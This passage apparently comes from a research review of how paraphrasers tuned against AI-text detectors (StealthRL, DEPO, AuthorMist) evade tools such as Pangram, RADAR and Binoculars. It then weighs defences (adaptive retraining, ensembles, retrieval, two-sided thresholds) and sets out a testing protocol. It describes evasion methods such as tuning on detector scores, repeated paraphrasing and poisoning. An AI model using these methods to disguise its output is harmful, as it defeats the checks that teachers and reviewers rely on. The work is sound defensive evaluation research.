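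Pangram's detection rate, which counts text labelled "AI-assisted" as half a detection, fell from 96% on ordinary machine abstracts to 27% on these. Pangram's accuracy on human abstracts was essentially perfect in both cases, so a lower threshold might have recovered some of the loss.

Ren and colleagues also trained their own classifier on human abstracts and ordinary machine versions. It had no influence on the rewriting, but it also failed on the rewrites. Evasion therefore seems to have carried over from a commercial detector to a small open classifier, whereas StealthRL's evasion of open detectors carried over poorly in the other direction. The two attacks are too different to show whether transfer is generally easier in one direction.

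### Detectors that adapt to incoming text

Ren and colleagues propose a different kind of defence, test-time adaptation, in which the detector retrains on the unlabelled texts that people submit to it. An ordinary detector stays fixed after release, so an evader can keep trying until something works. Retraining can help because hundreds of texts rewritten in the same way tend to resemble one another, even though each may look human by itself.

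The detector needs labelled human texts $H$ and an unlabelled batch $U$ that contains both human and machine writing. In the idealised version, it looks for the classifier $f$ that solves

$$\min_f \Pr_{U}(f = \text{human}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{H}(f = \text{human}) = 1.$$

The classifier must accept all the known human texts while accepting as little of the batch as possible. Suppose a quarter of the batch is human. A classifier that wrongly accepts half the machine texts accepts 62.5% of the batch. A perfect one accepts 25%, and no classifier can accept less without rejecting human writing. Minimizing acceptance this way therefore finds the right classifier without any texts labeled as machine-written.

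In practice, nobody knows what share of the batch is human-written, so the method estimates it. It then sets aside that share of the batch, choosing the texts that look most human, trains on the rest as if they were all machine-written, and repeats.

This detector caught 93.3% of the disguised text, compared with Pangram's 27%. Zewe, in MIT News, describes the first figure as 93% accuracy, but it is a detection rate and doesn't count human text wrongly flagged as AI-written. Zewe also reports that Ren and colleagues will present the work at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

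The two figures aren't a fair comparison of the detectors. The agent had tuned the text against Pangram, whereas the attack on the adaptive detector was apparently a transferred one. The adaptive detector had also trained on other samples of the same rewrites, mixed into a batch in which three quarters of the sentences were machine-written. It only had to handle scientific abstracts, whereas Pangram is meant for all kinds of writing. The comparison favoured Pangram in one respect, because it judged whole abstracts while the adaptive detector judged single sentences.

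In the last round of the experiment, the adaptive detector caught 99% of machine sentences but also flagged roughly one human sentence in ten. This false positive rate follows from its balanced accuracy of 94.4%, which is the average of its accuracy on machine and human text. The rate is far too high for accusing individual writers, although combining the verdicts on several sentences might help.

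### Was the adaptive detector itself attacked?

In the later rounds, the agent worked against the adaptive detector and beat it, but only while Ren and colleagues kept the detector's unlabelled batch fixed. The detector recovered after they retrained it on a batch that included the new rewrites.

An ordinary supervised classifier went through the same rounds, with labelled examples of the earlier attacks added to its training each time. Training on past attacks made the classifier harder to beat, since the agent needed more attempts as the rounds went on, but it still caught only 49.2% of the machine sentences in the last round. RADAR is trained on the same principle, but that training ends when its developers release the detector.

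Ren and colleagues think their test is conservative because a detector that changes during the attack should be harder to optimise against. Their argument is plausible for an attacker who only watches the scores, but it doesn't cover one who tries to influence what the detector learns. They acknowledge that poisoned data might be a weakness.

The method also depends on many people using similar tools. If a teacher has 25 essays and one was rewritten in an unusual way, the detector has no large group of similar rewrites to learn from. The human texts in the batch must also resemble the labelled ones. If they don't, the objective above may train the detector to reject them along with the machine texts.

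Ren and colleagues studied that last problem by assuming that reliable human writing ended in 2010. A fixed classifier recognised 85.9% of human sentences from that year but only 73.4% of those from 2020. To adapt to newer human writing, they used known machine text as the labelled class instead of human text. This version recognised about 90% of human sentences throughout but was worse at catching machine text.

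### Combining several detectors

If a policy evades one detector and leaves another intact, using both should help. The simplest combination flags a text when either detector flags it. With miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, the share of machine texts that both miss lies between

$$\max(0,\; m_1 + m_2 - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(m_1, m_2).$$

The exact value depends on how much the two sets of missed texts overlap. The next table applies these limits to miss rates from Wang and colleagues for the MAGE classifier and RADAR.

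| Rewrites | MAGE classifier misses | RADAR misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE-tuned policy, MAGE texts | 73% | 36% | 9–36% |
| MAGE-tuned policy, RAID texts | 86% | 65% | 51–65% |
| RADAR-tuned policy, RAID texts | 19% | 95% | 14–19% |

Using both detectors is never worse than using the better one alone, and it doesn't require knowing in advance which detector the policy was tuned against. In the second row, though, at least half the rewrites evade both.

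Flagging a text when either detector flags it also leads to more false accusations. The pair's false positive rate can be as high as the sum of the two separate rates, so two detectors each set to 1% may together flag 2% of human texts. Keeping the total at 1% means making both thresholds stricter, which loses some of the extra detections. A detector that performs close to chance on the attacked text isn't worth including, since it raises the false positive rate about as much as the detection rate.

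Even combined, detectors can miss most rewrites when their thresholds are strict. With each threshold set at a 1% false positive rate, the four detectors in Ranganath and Ramesh's full test could together catch at most 9.5% of StealthRL's rewrites, nearly all of them through the MAGE classifier, and might flag up to 4% of human texts. Adding RADAR would probably have caught many more, since it still caught most of StealthRL's rewrites in Wang and colleagues' tests.

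An ensemble can help a lot if one member still works, but four detectors that fail together are hardly better than one. Averaging the scores can even remove the advantage of having a working member. Suppose a rewrite scores two standard deviations above the human average on RADAR and two below it on Binoculars. The average is zero, so the text looks like typical human writing, although RADAR alone would have caught it.

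Hu and colleagues report that combining carefully chosen and weighted detectors can improve performance. But choosing and weighting them well requires examples of the attack, and the best weights for one policy could be bad for the next. An attacker who knows the ensemble can also tune against its combined score. Ranganath and Ramesh did this with two quite different detectors, and both detectors then caught almost nothing.

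The commercial services might make a better ensemble. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero together would have raised no false alarms on the 495 human passages and missed at most 10% of the imitations. The exact miss rate depends on how many passages both missed, and there was probably some overlap because both did worst on scientific writing by Gemini. Adding Originality.ai might reduce the misses further, but it would add 19 false alarms.

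### Looking up stored outputs

In 2023, Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence based on meaning rather than style. The company that runs a language model stores everything the model generates. To check a suspicious passage, it searches these records for a text with nearly the same meaning. A paraphrase keeps the original's meaning, so the search should find the stored copy even if the paraphrase's wording looks human.

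In one test, searching a database of 15 million model outputs for similar text detected 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts, at a false positive rate of 1%. None of the paraphrases was tuned against a detector, but tuning against style-based detectors shouldn't help much against this method. The similarity terms in StealthRL and DEPO help the defender, because they reward the paraphraser for staying close to the original text, which is in the database.

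Paraphrasing a text repeatedly can weaken its match with the stored model output that a retrieval detector compares it with. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* reports that repeated paraphrasing defeated a detector of this type. To evade detection this way, the attacker has to accept losing a little of the original meaning in each round.

The practical limits are probably more serious. Only the company that produced a text can look it up, so a school would need the cooperation of every major provider. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no such record. Companies would also have to keep users' private conversations and let outsiders search them in some form. And a match doesn't prove who came up with the ideas, since the database would also include students' own drafts that a chatbot had polished.

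## What must a test show before a robustness claim can be generalised?

A test supports a general robustness claim only if it shows that the detector withstands attacks designed against it, for stated kinds of text and at a stated false positive rate. A paraphraser tuned against another detector can refute the claim by evading this one, but its failure to do so doesn't establish the claim.

### What passing and failing show

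A claim that a detector is robust to paraphrasing covers every paraphraser, including ones nobody has built yet. One paraphraser that gets most of its rewrites past the detector is enough to refute the claim, but the failure of one paraphraser doesn't show that others would fail too.

Researchers who defend image classifiers against adversarial examples faced this problem earlier. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that a defence is effective only if no attack can get past it, so its developers must try as hard as they can to break it. They call resisting attacks that weren't designed for the defence "necessary but not sufficient", and a detector that withstands a paraphraser tuned against another detector has shown only this kind of resistance.

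In Wang and colleagues' tests on RAID, the MAGE classifier missed only 19% of the rewrites from the policy tuned against RADAR, which on its own would look like decent robustness. But it missed 86% of a different sample rewritten by the policy tuned against MAGE itself.

Passing a test should raise confidence in a detector more when fewer weak detectors would also pass. Imagine 100 detectors, of which 30 are robust to direct attacks. All 30 withstand a paraphraser tuned against another detector, but so do 42 of the other 70. A detector that passes this test therefore has a 42% chance of being robust (30 out of 72). If a particular direct attack exposes all but seven of the weak detectors, a detector that passes it has an 81% chance of being robust (30 out of 37).

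A direct attack can also be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they re-examined, although nearly all had already been tested with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed against the defence under test. One common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. By that standard, running a finished StealthRL or DEPO policy against a new detector is a transfer test, even though each policy was an adaptive attack on the detector it was tuned against.

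Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that a direct attack succeeds more often than a transferred one. If it doesn't, the direct attack probably needs more work. The generators that Nicks and colleagues tuned fail this check, because tuning against log rank hurt the larger RoBERTa detector more than tuning against RoBERTa itself did. Their direct attack therefore probably understated how weak that detector was.

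A detector trained on attacks must still be tested against new ones. Tramèr and colleagues found that a model trained on a weak attack doesn't resist stronger ones, and RADAR later failed against a policy tuned on its scores, which is consistent with that finding. In *Modeling the Attack*, Sai Teja and Yadagiri (2025) report a similar result for a detector hardened in the usual way, by training on attacked text. It handled superficial noise well but caught only 48.8% of machine text, at a 1% false positive rate, under attacks that changed the wording more deeply. Their proposed detector, which also measures how a text differs from a cleaned-up version of itself, did much better on the same attacks, but that result doesn't establish how it would do against a paraphraser tuned to beat it.

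### What the claim covers

"Robust to paraphrasing" is too vague to test. Anyone could refute the literal claim by replacing the machine text with a page of human writing. Carlini and colleagues ask for a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A detector's threat model should specify how closely a rewrite must keep the original meaning, whether the attacker can see the detector's scores, and what kinds of text are included.

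An attack outside those limits doesn't refute the claim. StealthRL's rewrites of MAGE texts had an average BERTScore of 0.613, far below the minimum of 0.85 that Wang and colleagues set for DEPO. Its success refutes the claim that a detector catches every rewrite, but it's much weaker evidence against a claim about faithful paraphrases, since many of its rewrites may not qualify. Under Ranganath and Ramesh's own threat model, a rewrite must be fluent and grammatical and keep the original meaning, and their quality ratings suggest that StealthRL's rewrites often didn't meet that standard.

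Average rates of evasion and meaning preservation aren't enough to settle a robustness claim, because only rewrites that do both count as successful attacks under such a claim. If 80% of a policy's rewrites evade a detector and 70% keep the meaning, the share that does both could be anything from 50% to 70%.

Claims that attacks no longer work need the same care. *Attacking Only Half the Data* has a section headed "Paraphrasing no longer evades most detectors", but that finding comes from a single pass of DIPPER, and the paper says it didn't test paraphrasers tuned for evasion. Even for DIPPER, the heading describes only the AUC results. At the fixed threshold, every detector caught fewer machine texts after paraphrasing.

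### An AUC of 0.055 is a long way from chance

StealthRL reduces the AUCs of Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT to 0.055 and 0.089. Ranganath and Ramesh describe this as "close to random chance", but chance is 0.5, and AUCs this far below it indicate reversed separation. Howard (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, describes an AUC of zero as a perfect classifier read backwards. Multiplying the Binoculars scores by −1 would raise the AUC from 0.055 to 0.945. Its AUC on the original texts was 0.705, so Binoculars separates the rewrites from human writing better than it separated the originals.

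The catch rates also show the reversal. At a threshold that flags 5% of human texts, Binoculars flagged 0.5% of the rewrites, while a detector working at chance would flag about 5%.

Averaging AUCs across detectors hides reversals in individual detectors. Two of the four detectors fell far below 0.5, the AUC expected by chance, so the average distance from 0.5 rose from 0.29 to 0.36. The mean AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.43, which on its own suggests that the detectors had dropped to roughly chance.

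Reversed separation can also make a defence look better than it is. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), replacing between 5% and 50% of the words at random lowered the average AUC of a detector based on word ranks from 0.949 to 0.068. Limiting the influence of extreme words raised it to 0.551. That is an improvement for someone who flags only high scores, but it removed almost all of the separation for someone willing to flag low scores too.

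To use both ends of the score range, a detector needs a two-sided threshold, which flags unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. (*Attacking Only Half the Data* uses "two-sided" differently, to mean attacking both human and machine text.) Reversing the score instead would make the detector miss ordinary machine text.

In an invented example, a detector's scores for human text follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Scores for ordinary machine text are centred on 3 and scores for rewritten text on −3, with the same spread.

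| Rule | Human texts flagged | Ordinary machine text caught | Rewritten text caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the highest scores | 1% | 75% | 0% |
| Flag both ends, 0.5% of human texts at each | 1% | 66% | 66% |
| Flag both ends, 1% of human texts at each | 2% | 75% | 75% |

To catch the rewritten text, the detector must therefore either miss more ordinary machine text or wrongly flag more honest writers, 200 instead of 100 in every 10,000. The extra writers flagged are those whose writing the detector rates as most human. If the detector relies on predictable wording, they might include people who write in dialect or make a lot of mistakes.

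It isn't clear how well this would work for Binoculars. By the bound used earlier for the peer-review classifier, a reversed AUC of 0.945 guarantees that a lower threshold flagging 10% of human texts would catch at least 45% of the rewrites, but it guarantees nothing for a threshold flagging 1%. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the catch rate at 1% would be about 47%, but the real scores don't. On the original texts, the same assumption predicts that Binoculars would catch about 6% at a 1% false positive rate, whereas Binoculars caught 37%.

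A policy could also be tuned against the two-sided rule, but it would have to produce typical human scores instead of the lowest ones. The rule might still help, since typical scores may be harder to produce deliberately, but this needs to be tested.

Wang and colleagues report how far each AUC is from 0.5, which counts reversed separation as separation and hides its direction. For Binoculars, this distance barely changed, from 0.19 on the original MAGE texts to 0.17 on AuthorMist's rewrites, while the miss rate doubled from 47% to 95%. The order of the human and AI scores has probably reversed, though the table isn't enough to confirm it. Reporting the AUC itself would avoid the ambiguity.

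### The threshold can reverse a ranking of attacks

The next table gives the MAGE classifier's miss rates on rewrites of MAGE texts, from Wang and colleagues. The two columns differ only in the threshold.

| Text | Missed at a threshold of 0.5 | Missed at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7% | 7.8% |
| Plain paraphrase | 3.0% | 27.6% |
| AuthorMist | 5.9% | 32.1% |
| Picked from four by detector score | 9.4% | 48.9% |
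| StealthRL | 2.1% | 78.9% |
| Look-alike characters | 0.5% | 84.9% |
| DEPO | 72.5% | 95.7% |

At a threshold of 0.5, StealthRL looks slightly worse than a plain paraphrase. At the stricter threshold, set for a 1% false positive rate, it gets nearly three times as many texts through as the paraphrase does, and the look-alike character attack moves from last place to second. About 77% of StealthRL's rewrites score between the two thresholds, so the choice of threshold determines whether the attack appears to succeed.

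Both columns are correct, but the first is hard to use without knowing how many human texts the 0.5 threshold flags. StealthRL's rewrites had an AUC of 0.959, so the miss rate averages 4.1% across all false positive rates. If the human samples were comparable, that average implies that the threshold flags at least roughly 2% of human texts. The true figure could be much higher.

Researchers also need to set the threshold on different human texts from the ones they use to check it. Ranganath and Ramesh used the same 15,310 human texts for both, so their false positive rate was 1% by construction. With so many texts, this hardly distorts the catch rates, but the test can't show whether the threshold drifts on new texts. *Attacking Only Half the Data* set its thresholds on half of its human texts and checked them on the other half, measuring false positive rates of 1.1% on one corpus and 0.9%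 on the other.

Even a well-checked threshold can fail if honest writers use paraphrasers too. At the thresholds from that experiment, Binoculars flagged 14% of human texts that DIPPER had paraphrased, a version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%, and RADAR flagged 3%. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.93 at separating paraphrased machine text from untouched human text, but 0.81 when both had been paraphrased. Some of its performance in the first comparison therefore came from detecting DIPPER's paraphrasing rather than machine authorship.

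### Thousands of texts, four detectors

Ranganath and Ramesh give a 95% confidence interval of 0.052 to 0.058 for the Binoculars AUC and say that such narrow intervals confirm the reliability of their estimates. They computed the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the same texts and measuring how much the result changes. This shows how the result might vary with other texts from the same pool, but not what would happen with another detector, because the detectors stay the same in every sample.

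Suppose researchers test $k$ detectors on $n$ texts each and want to know how the average detector would perform. The variance of their estimate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{k\,n},$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance between detectors and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance between texts. With 14,656 machine texts, the second term almost disappears. The first doesn't shrink at all, however many texts they add.

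The four detectors' AUCs on StealthRL's rewrites are 0.055, 0.089, 0.691 and 0.891. If these detectors were a random sample of all detectors, the standard 95% interval for the average AUC would run from −0.24 to 1.10, which is wider than the full range of possible values, 0 to 1. The interval is not suitable for reporting as an estimate, but it gives a fair idea of how little we can learn about detectors in general from four of them.

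Unanimous results are also weaker than they look. If all $k$ detectors in a random sample fail, the share of detectors that would survive could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

at 95% confidence. That is 53% for four detectors and 45% for five. Bringing it down to 5% takes 59.

In practice, researchers choose detectors that are well known and easy to run, and many of these are related. If results on any two detectors have a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ detectors carry about as much information as

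$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five detectors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7, and the 45% above becomes roughly 83%. The five that Wang and colleagues tested include two related pairs, RADAR with the larger RoBERTa detector and Binoculars with Fast-DetectGPT. Adding a third detector of either kind would make the table longer without adding much evidence.

Tuning is a further source of uncertainty, because a paraphraser trained again with a different random seed might transfer differently. Measuring that variation takes several training runs, since resampling the texts doesn't capture it either.

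### Can a small version stand in for Binoculars?

Ranganath and Ramesh tested the GPT-2 version of Binoculars, as did Wang and colleagues. This version takes less compute to run than the default Falcon pair, but changing a detector's scoring model can completely change the result of an attack.

The clearest evidence comes from *Attacking Only Half the Data*, which ran Fast-DetectGPT with several scoring models on the same RAID texts. The last column gives the share of machine-generated text detected at a 1% false positive rate, before and after DIPPER paraphrased it.

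| Scoring model | AUC, original | AUC, look-alike characters | Caught before and after DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.725 | 0.96 | 38% → 26% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.763 | 0.81 | 58% → 53% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.828 | 0.52 | 69% → 59% |
| Falcon-7B pair | 0.854 | 0.84 | – |

With GPT-2, the look-alike characters made the machine text easier to rank above untouched human text, but with GPT-Neo they reduced the detector's performance to near chance. Someone who tested only one version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

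The results are more consistent across versions for paraphrasing, which lowered the catch rate in all three cases. But the share of catches lost was 32% with GPT-2 and only 9% with GPT-2 XL. A small stand-in may give the right direction for a paraphrasing attack's effect but a poor estimate of its size.

The StealthRL result is evidence about a GPT-2 version of Binoculars that caught 37% of the original MAGE texts. The Falcon version might fail as badly, or it might still detect a larger share of the texts it caught before they were rewritten. Running the Falcon version on the existing rewrites would show which, without any new tuning.

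### A protocol

A test that could support a general claim would need roughly the following:

1. **A stated claim.** Before running anything, say which texts, rewrites, attackers and false positive rate the claim covers.
2. **A full table.** Tune a policy against every detector and test every policy on every detector. Repeat the tuning with different seeds.
3. **Held-out families and corpora.** Group detectors by base model, training data and method, then report transfer to other groups separately. Test on a corpus that neither the policy nor the detectors have seen, and list the generators in it. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Binoculars had an AUC of 1.000 on ChatGPT text and 0.430 on randomly sampled text from the older model MPT, with no attack at all.
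4. **A plain paraphrase.** Make it with the same model before tuning, from the same texts.
5. **Fixed thresholds.** Set them on separate human texts and leave them alone. Report how many new human texts they flag, both untouched and paraphrased.
6. **A meaning check on every text.** Count an attack as successful only if the rewrite both evades the detector and keeps the meaning.
7. **Both ends of the scale.** Report the AUC with its direction, and a two-sided result at the same total false positive rate as the ordinary one.
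8. **An adaptive attack.** Tune against the complete system, including any ensemble or two-sided rule, and keep going until more tuning stops helping.

The meaning check can also be used to test the attack. Carlini and colleagues advise checking that an attack succeeds more often when it is allowed to change the input more. DEPO passes this test. Raising its minimum similarity score nearly eliminated its evasion, and lowering the minimum from 0.85 to 0.80 raised its average evasion reward from 0.707 to 0.867.

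Several different attacks test robustness better than many similar ones, and a text should count as evading the detector if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If one paraphraser gets 40% of the texts past a detector and another gets a different 40% past it, an attacker who can try both succeeds on 80% of the texts. Reporting only one paraphraser's result would halve the apparent risk.

### Reading an invented table

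Suppose researchers follow this protocol with four detectors. A and B are supervised classifiers built on the same base model, C is a zero-shot detector, and D is a supervised detector of a different design, hardened against paraphrasing. The table gives the percentage of machine texts each detector catches at a 1% false positive rate on a held-out corpus, counting only rewrites that keep the meaning. Bold marks the direct attacks.

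| Test detector | Original | Plain paraphrase | Tuned on A | Tuned on B | Tuned on C | Tuned on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | **10** | 25 | 60 | 75 |
| B | 85 | 75 | 20 | **15** | 65 | 70 |
| C | 80 | 50 | 45 | 48 | **5** | 50 |
| D | 88 | 84 | 80 | 82 | 78 | **30** |

The direct attack is the strongest in every row, so none of them is obviously broken. These are the claims that the cells support:

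| Cells | What they support | What they don't support |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, each under the other's policy | Evasion transfers between these two related classifiers | Evasion transfers between supervised detectors generally |
| C under the policies tuned on A and B | Rewording hurts C, and the tuning adds little | C is robust to paraphrasing |
| A and B under the policy tuned on C | Some evasion transfers from this zero-shot detector to these classifiers | It transfers equally well in the other direction |
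| D under the policies tuned on A, B and C | D resists these three transferred attacks | D resists tuned paraphrasers |
| D under its own policy | The claim that D resists tuned paraphrasers is false | D is useless against every paraphraser |
| A, B and C under the policy tuned on D | This policy adds little or no evasion on these three detectors | Policies tuned on hardened detectors don't transfer |

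Detector C shows why a test needs a plain paraphrase for comparison. C's catch rate drops from 80% to 45% under the paraphraser tuned against A, but plain paraphrasing alone accounts for 30 of those 35 points, leaving only 5 that come from transfer.

An average across detectors can mislead if it doesn't separate those closely related to the one attacked from the rest. Compared with plain paraphrasing, the paraphraser tuned against A lowers the catch rate by 55 points on B, 5 on C and 4 on D, an average of 21. Without B, which is closely related to A, the average is 4.5. A paper that reported only the average of 21 could make the attack look broadly transferable, although most of the effect came from B.

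C catches 5% of the rewrites under its own policy, and interpreting that figure requires the AUC for the same cell. An AUC of 0.50 would mean C can no longer tell these rewrites from human text. If the AUC is 0.08, C still separates the two but usually scores the rewrites as more human than the human text, so a two-sided threshold might recover some of the catches.

These tests take a lot of compute, since four detectors, two tuning corpora and three seeds would require 24 policies. Researchers who can tune only one policy should tune it against the detector whose robustness they want to claim. In this example, only the policy tuned on D, out of the four, reveals D's weakness.
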